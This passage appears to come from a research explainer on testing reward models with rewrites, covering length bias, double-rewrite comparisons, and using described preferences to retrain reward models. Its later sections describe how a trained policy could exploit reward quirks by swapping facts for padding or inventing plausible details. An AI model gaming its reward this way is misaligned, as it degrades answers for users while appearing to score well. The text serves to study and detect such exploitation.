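Requiring success at both adding and removing a behaviour gives some protection against the errors that Reber and colleagues found. A writer that tidies every response it rewrites tends to raise the reward, which makes adding look more successful and removing less so. Adding did succeed more often than removing for all but one of the explainers trained on rewrites. Because He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original, the side effects of rewriting still affect the size of each change. For the prompt "Why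 can cattle fly?", the described behaviour was answering directly before giving context. Putting "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start of a muddled response raised the reward by 2.7, but it also made the response clearly correct. Moving the answer to the end of the other response, which was correct throughout, lowered the reward by only 1.3.

Another example shows why human reasons are the wrong standard for this kind of explanation. Two responses try to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, whose answer is −1. One works through several steps and arrives at 24, and the other states 4, so both are wrong. The scoring model gives the first a higher score, and the description about step-by-step explanations passes in both directions. No careful reviewer would prefer a wrong answer because it was explained step by step, but the description is correct about what the model rewards.

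The descriptions also helped repair reward models. From 50 pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspicious preferences, including ones for padding, polished language and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty. They added these features to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward model to keep preferring the other response. For RM-Mistral-7B, accuracy on a benchmark of such tricks rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of that gain did not depend on the descriptions. The descriptions mattered more on a second benchmark, which tests for biases. Accuracy there was 69.0% before training, 70.1% after training on ordinary data and 74.5% after training on the modified responses.

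### Does the model reward length?

Length is the most familiar suspect because longer responses often have higher rewards in recorded data. They also tend to contain more information. Suppose responses use 20 words for each fact, and consider two scoring models:

- Model P gives 2 points per fact and nothing for length.
- Model Q gives 1.5 points per fact and 0.025 points per word.

Models P and Q both give 6 points to a response with three facts in 60 words and 12 points to one with six facts in 120 words. The description "prefers longer responses" picks the winner every time for both models. Q gives half a point for every 20 words, but no test on these recorded responses can distinguish it from P, because both models give them the same scores. If a writer pads the first response to 120 words without adding a fact, P still gives it 6 points, while Q gives it 7.5.

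Real rewrites are less clean. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, four of them long and four short. GPT-4o changed the length of each answer and then changed it back, and a scoring model called ArmoRM rated every version. The averages over these eight answers are:

| Comparison | Reward of longer minus shorter |
|---|---|
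| Long originals and short originals | 0.014 |
| Each original and its first rewrite | 0.019 |
| Each answer's two rewrites | 0.002 |

The longer version scores higher in all eight single-rewrite comparisons but in only five of the eight double-rewrite comparisons. For example, the score of a short answer about solid-state drives rose from 0.134 to 0.174 when GPT-4o lengthened it, but fell only to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain came from changes that shortening did not undo, probably better formatting and cleaner prose.

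Eight answers are too few to be conclusive, but the full results show the same pattern. Across the scoring models that Reber and colleagues tested, length had a much larger effect in recorded data than with double rewrites. They suggest that the reported bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of comparing recorded responses. One of the models was designed to correct several supposed biases in FsfairX, including length. With double rewrites, its improvement on length looks smaller than it does in recorded data, and the model may have begun to penalise complexity.

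The result depends on how GPT-4o lengthens a text. Shortening an answer removes details that a second rewrite can't recover. After both rewrites, one long answer about moving from the website Digg contained filler about what a journey it had been. For answers that start long, the double rewrite therefore compares a short text with a padded one. This comparison comes close to measuring the effect of length alone, but it provides little evidence about whether the reward model favors the extra information that long answers usually contain.

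The rewriting test shows what a policy trained against the reward can exploit. Model Q scores a response with three facts and 300 words at 12 points, the same as one with six facts and 120 words, so a policy can replace information with padding without losing reward. With model P, the policy gains nothing by doing this.

The correlation still helps predict how long the responses will become. Training makes the higher-scoring of the policy's own responses more likely. If the higher-scoring responses contain more facts and are therefore longer, the average length will rise even under model P. A developer who sees responses getting longer can't conclude that the reward model rewards length, and penalising length could remove useful information.

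A policy may also never discover a preference that a rewriting test finds. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy note that some of the biases they found involve text that a policy is very unlikely to write. For example, a policy can't earn a reward for putting three spaces between words if it never does so. If it already invents plausible details, though, it can start to do so more often. To estimate the risk that a policy will exploit a preference, developers can count how often the attribute appears in its responses, and repeat the rewriting test on those responses as training proceeds.
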